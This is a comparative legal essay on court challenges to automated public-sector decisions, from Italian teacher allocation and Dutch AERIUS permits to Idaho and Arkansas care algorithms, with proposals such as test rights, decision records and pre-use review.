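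German administrative courts can get a similar result without formally shifting the burden of proof. They cannot force an authority to disclose evidence, but they can rule against one that withholds it.

The Tallinn Administrative Court in Estonia was less generous to claimants in 2022. Software checked notifications about forestry work and was supposed to pass problematic ones to an official. The court recognised that the software might fail to do so, and would have found for the complainants if they had shown that this happened in their cases, but they had not. An outsider may find such a failure very hard to prove.

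It makes more sense to put the burden on whoever could reasonably be expected to have the evidence than always on the authority, because a claimant may be the only person with a payslip. A claimant can usually produce last month's payslip, but not one from five years ago, which many Robodebt recipients had to provide. Only the agency can produce the error rate of its fraud model.

### Italian teachers and Dutch permits

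Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools around the country. It sent some teachers far from home and gave the places they had wanted to lower-ranked colleagues. Teachers challenged the results, and in 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on the algorithm in judgment 2270 and again in judgments 8472, 8473 and 8474.

The court accepted that authorities may use algorithms, even for decisions that involve discretion. But the people affected must be able to find out and understand the rule the software applies. They should be able to learn which priorities the authority set and which data it treated as relevant. The court gave no weight to the software companies' wish for confidentiality, because a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that goes with it. The court also required the involvement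 of a person who can check, confirm or reject the algorithm's result.

The teachers won because the ministry had not made the allocation understandable. They did not have to find the mistake in the software first, and they had no way to look for it. But annulling an allocation does not give any individual teacher a specific post.

In 2017, a regional court in Rome held that a description of an algorithm was not enough and that the authority had to hand over the source code. Spain's Supreme Court reached a similar result in September 2025, when it gave the non-profit Civio access to the code of BOSCO, a program that determines who can get a discount on electricity bills. Civio can have programmers compare the code with the law, but most applicants could not, and would learn more from the income figure that BOSCO used for them.

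Dutch courts have focused on the disclosure of data and assumptions. The leading case concerned AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project would deposit on protected nature sites. Authorities relied on it when they granted permits. In May 2017 the Council of State ruled that an authority must disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind such calculations fully, promptly and without waiting for a request. A court can order an authority to disclose them if it has not done so, and can annul the decision if the authority does not comply.

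In July 2018 the same court limited this duty mainly to the data that an authority enters for the particular decision. People who want standard data, such as the complete dataset, have to request it and say that they need it for their appeal. The Dutch contribution to the comparative study advises making such requests early and specifying the data, which is hard for someone who has never seen the dataset.

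In August 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court applied the duty of disclosure to automated property valuations used for tax. A homeowner could then learn, for example, that the model had used the wrong floor area, and prove the error with a floor plan. The Dutch rulings therefore give ordinary people a better chance of contesting a result than a right to source code would. They are less useful against a fault in the model itself, since an owner whose data are correct may see nothing wrong.

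### Two American care algorithms

Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Some of the people affected sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and a federal court ordered the state to hand over the formula.

The formula turned out to be in a spreadsheet. The state had derived it from past records, after discarding about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. Experts for the claimants could now test it, and in 2016 the judge held that it was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The case was a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people, most of whom could not have afforded a statistician. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new method, though the ruling itself did not give each of them a correct budget.

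In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses judge how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, and introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to an assessment. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was among those who lost hours. Litigation revealed that the software did not handle cerebral palsy correctly.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts because the state had probably not given the public proper notice of the new method, not because of that error. The claimants therefore kept their hours without having to prove that any calculation was wrong. But a state that loses on these grounds can introduce another algorithm if it follows the correct procedure, and Arkansas later adopted a different assessment tool.

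### Why few faults reach a court

Public Law Project warns that automated decision-making may develop unlawfully because courts examine so little of it. One reason is that a challenge can cost more than the claimant could recover. The back-pay claimant would have only 200 at stake. If the software makes the same mistake for 5,000 people, the total at stake is 1 million, but none of them has a good reason to spend 10,000 on an expert.

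*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal disputes about algorithms in the public and private sectors from 2012 to 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 in which they had none. Four claimants without access had received detailed explanations but still lost.

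At most, these figures suggest that people who get no evidence rarely succeed, and 11 cases are few even for that conclusion. They do not show that access helps claimants win, because lawyers may decline weak claims and judges may order disclosure more readily in strong ones, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart also coded every case alone, and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a case could count as one with access just because it was well prepared.

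English judicial review is poorly suited to finding faults in software. Judges usually decide on written evidence, seldom hear experts and do not normally order disclosure. A claimant must apply promptly, and within three months at the latest, which leaves little time to discover how an opaque system works. Sales recommends extending the deadline where necessary, admitting more expert evidence and allowing cross-examination of experts. He would also apply the authority's duty of candour before proceedings start, so that claimants can tell whether they have a case. If the code is commercially sensitive, the court could restrict who sees it, much as the Court of Justice provided for in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

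But experts and cross-examination would make each case slower and more expensive. Courts elsewhere have the same difficulty. Ferrari Zumbini finds that some appoint technical experts to examine code, and suggests that courts may need specialised sections.

A claimant can win without exposing a fault that affects others. A court can restore the missing 200 without asking what happened to anyone else's back pay. Under Robodebt, the department corrected the cases it lost but kept averaging other people's income. Sales points out that England has no formal procedure for examining all judicial review claims about the same algorithm together. He suggests choosing pilot cases or adapting the rules for group litigation.

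The UK Supreme Court has also limited challenges to whole policies. In *A* (2021), it held that a policy is unlawful if it imposes requirements that will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. It did not want judges to use statistics to decide whether a risk of unfairness was too high. A calculator that always puts back pay in the wrong month would probably fail this test. A model that wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest claimants who have recently moved, but only 10 per cent of other honest claimants, might pass because the problem is visible only in statistics. The claimants who had moved might have a stronger claim under equality law.

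Courts in some other countries have heard challenges to whole systems. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, which combined government data to look for likely benefit fraud, partly because the system was not transparent enough. In New York State, homeowners challenged a county's algorithmic reassessment of property values as rushed and arbitrary, and a judge let almost all of their claims proceed as a class action.

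A ruling against a whole system raises the question of what to do about past decisions. Sales thinks courts may have to devise orders that give an authority time to correct an expensive system that generally works well, rather than scrap it. This is reasonable if the authority stops applying the faulty rule at once, but much less so if people on low incomes keep losing money while it prepares an update.

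### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes letting people run altered versions of their own case through the model that made the decision. They could ask for access within 30 days of an adverse decision and submit up to 50 versions, without seeing the code. In his example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71.

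Maria would then have grounds for an appeal, though she would not win automatically. The employer would have to explain why the graduation year should matter. If the employer had not kept the version of the model used to reject her, the missing evidence would count against it.

The back-pay claimant could use the same method. Changing the payment's label from "wages" to "arrears" would leave the award at 400, showing that the software ignores the label. But all of Stewart's proposed grounds for appeal require the result to change when it should not. A right to test benefit software would also have to cover results that stay the same when the law requires them to change.

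Testing could help people cheat. Suppose a tax office checks every return with travel deductions above 3,000, and a taxpayer knows only that the threshold lies between 0 and 10,000. By testing 5,000, then 2,500, and halving the remaining range each time, the taxpayer could find the threshold to within 10 in ten attempts:

10,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 9.8.

Stewart argues that a limit of 50 tests stops people from mapping out a model. That may be true of a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, but 50 tests are enough to find a simple threshold. Stewart makes an exception for fraud detection, where only licensed representatives would run the tests. An authority could also cheat by making its software behave better during tests than in real cases, so regulators would need to run their own unannounced tests.

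An agency could offer tests of a fixed-rule calculator cheaply, and nobody gains an unfair advantage by learning how the law treats back pay. Keeping old versions of a fraud model working and supervising access to them would cost more and carry more risk, so it would make sense to start with calculators.

### A record from the time of the decision

Several problems with late reasons would be easier to solve if authorities recorded their reasons when they made the decision. Brandes proposes that somebody with only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work through it again and challenge it. If a decision involved judgment and nobody could simply recalculate it, the record should show this.

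For the back-pay claim, the agency might record that it received a figure of 400 from the payroll feed on 14 March, treated it as March earnings under a named regulation, and deducted half. It should also record the software version. If the claimant sued, the agency could expand on this entry but could not plausibly claim that it had based the deduction on savings.

Software can check only superficially whether such a record is complete. Brandes tested a standard format check on invented records, and it accepted one in which the fields for the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were empty. Stricter checks can catch empty fields, but a false record passes all of them. The New Zealand code for food that was "not an essential need" would pass too. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability, in which some described colleagues who adjusted or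 falsified records.

Automatic logs reduce the opportunity for this because the software can save its inputs and the rule it applies as it calculates. Adding them to a benefit calculator costs little. An official's own judgment is harder to record, and an official with two minutes per case may choose whichever entry closes the form fastest.

### Specialist scrutiny before use

A court reviews a system only after it has affected somebody. Ferrari Zumbini argues that where no official considers individual cases, authorities should test the software rigorously before they use it and review its results regularly. Sales mentions a possible algorithm commission with enough technical expertise to examine code, to which courts could refer cases that suggest a wider fault. The commission could also examine systems before authorities introduce them.

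Reviewers with sample cases could find the back-pay problem in an afternoon if one of them knew benefit law and thought to include arrears. A purely technical review would probably miss it, since the arithmetic is correct. Checking sample cases would cost far less per person than thousands of separate appeals, but it would delay useful software, and authorities change their systems so often that one approval would soon be out of date. It would be sensible to reserve full reviews for systems that can reduce or stop payments, and to repeat them when the rules change.

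Reviewers also need the power to stop a system. Government lawyers warned about income averaging before Robodebt began, and the department went ahead anyway.

### Law reform in England and Wales and in New Zealand

The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions by public bodies in England and Wales. The Commission calls a coherent legal framework for such decisions "the most significant current challenge in public law". It considers judicial review poorly suited to scrutinising these decisions, and notes that basic questions remain unsettled, such as whether an authority may lawfully use software for a particular statutory task.

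The project is to start with a scoping phase, in which the Commission identifies important government systems and the legal barriers they face. It will then look at general solutions and work with individual departments. The outcome could be a general legal framework, changes to the law in particular areas, or only a guide to good practice. The programme, published in September 2025, gives no dates for these phases.

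A separate Law Commission project on internal reconsideration could matter more to most claimants, because authorities settle many more benefit and tax disputes this way than courts and tribunals do. The Commission wants to find out how internal review can produce correct decisions earlier and how authorities can learn from the appeals they lose. It adopted the project in 2017 as part of its previous programme, and in 2025 still listed it among work that was under way or waiting for resources.

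New Zealand's justice minister requested a more recent review because the country has no general law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use automated decisions, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's April announcement, *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). The review also covers partly automated decisions, where software only assists an official. The Commission's president, Mark Hickford, is concerned about inconsistent practice, legal risk, and agencies avoiding useful software because they are unsure what the law allows.

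The New Zealand Law Commission expected to begin the review around the middle of 2026, and its newsletter, *Te Aka Kōrero No.33*, listed it as "Scoping". The Commission has since published terms of reference and lists the review as in progress.
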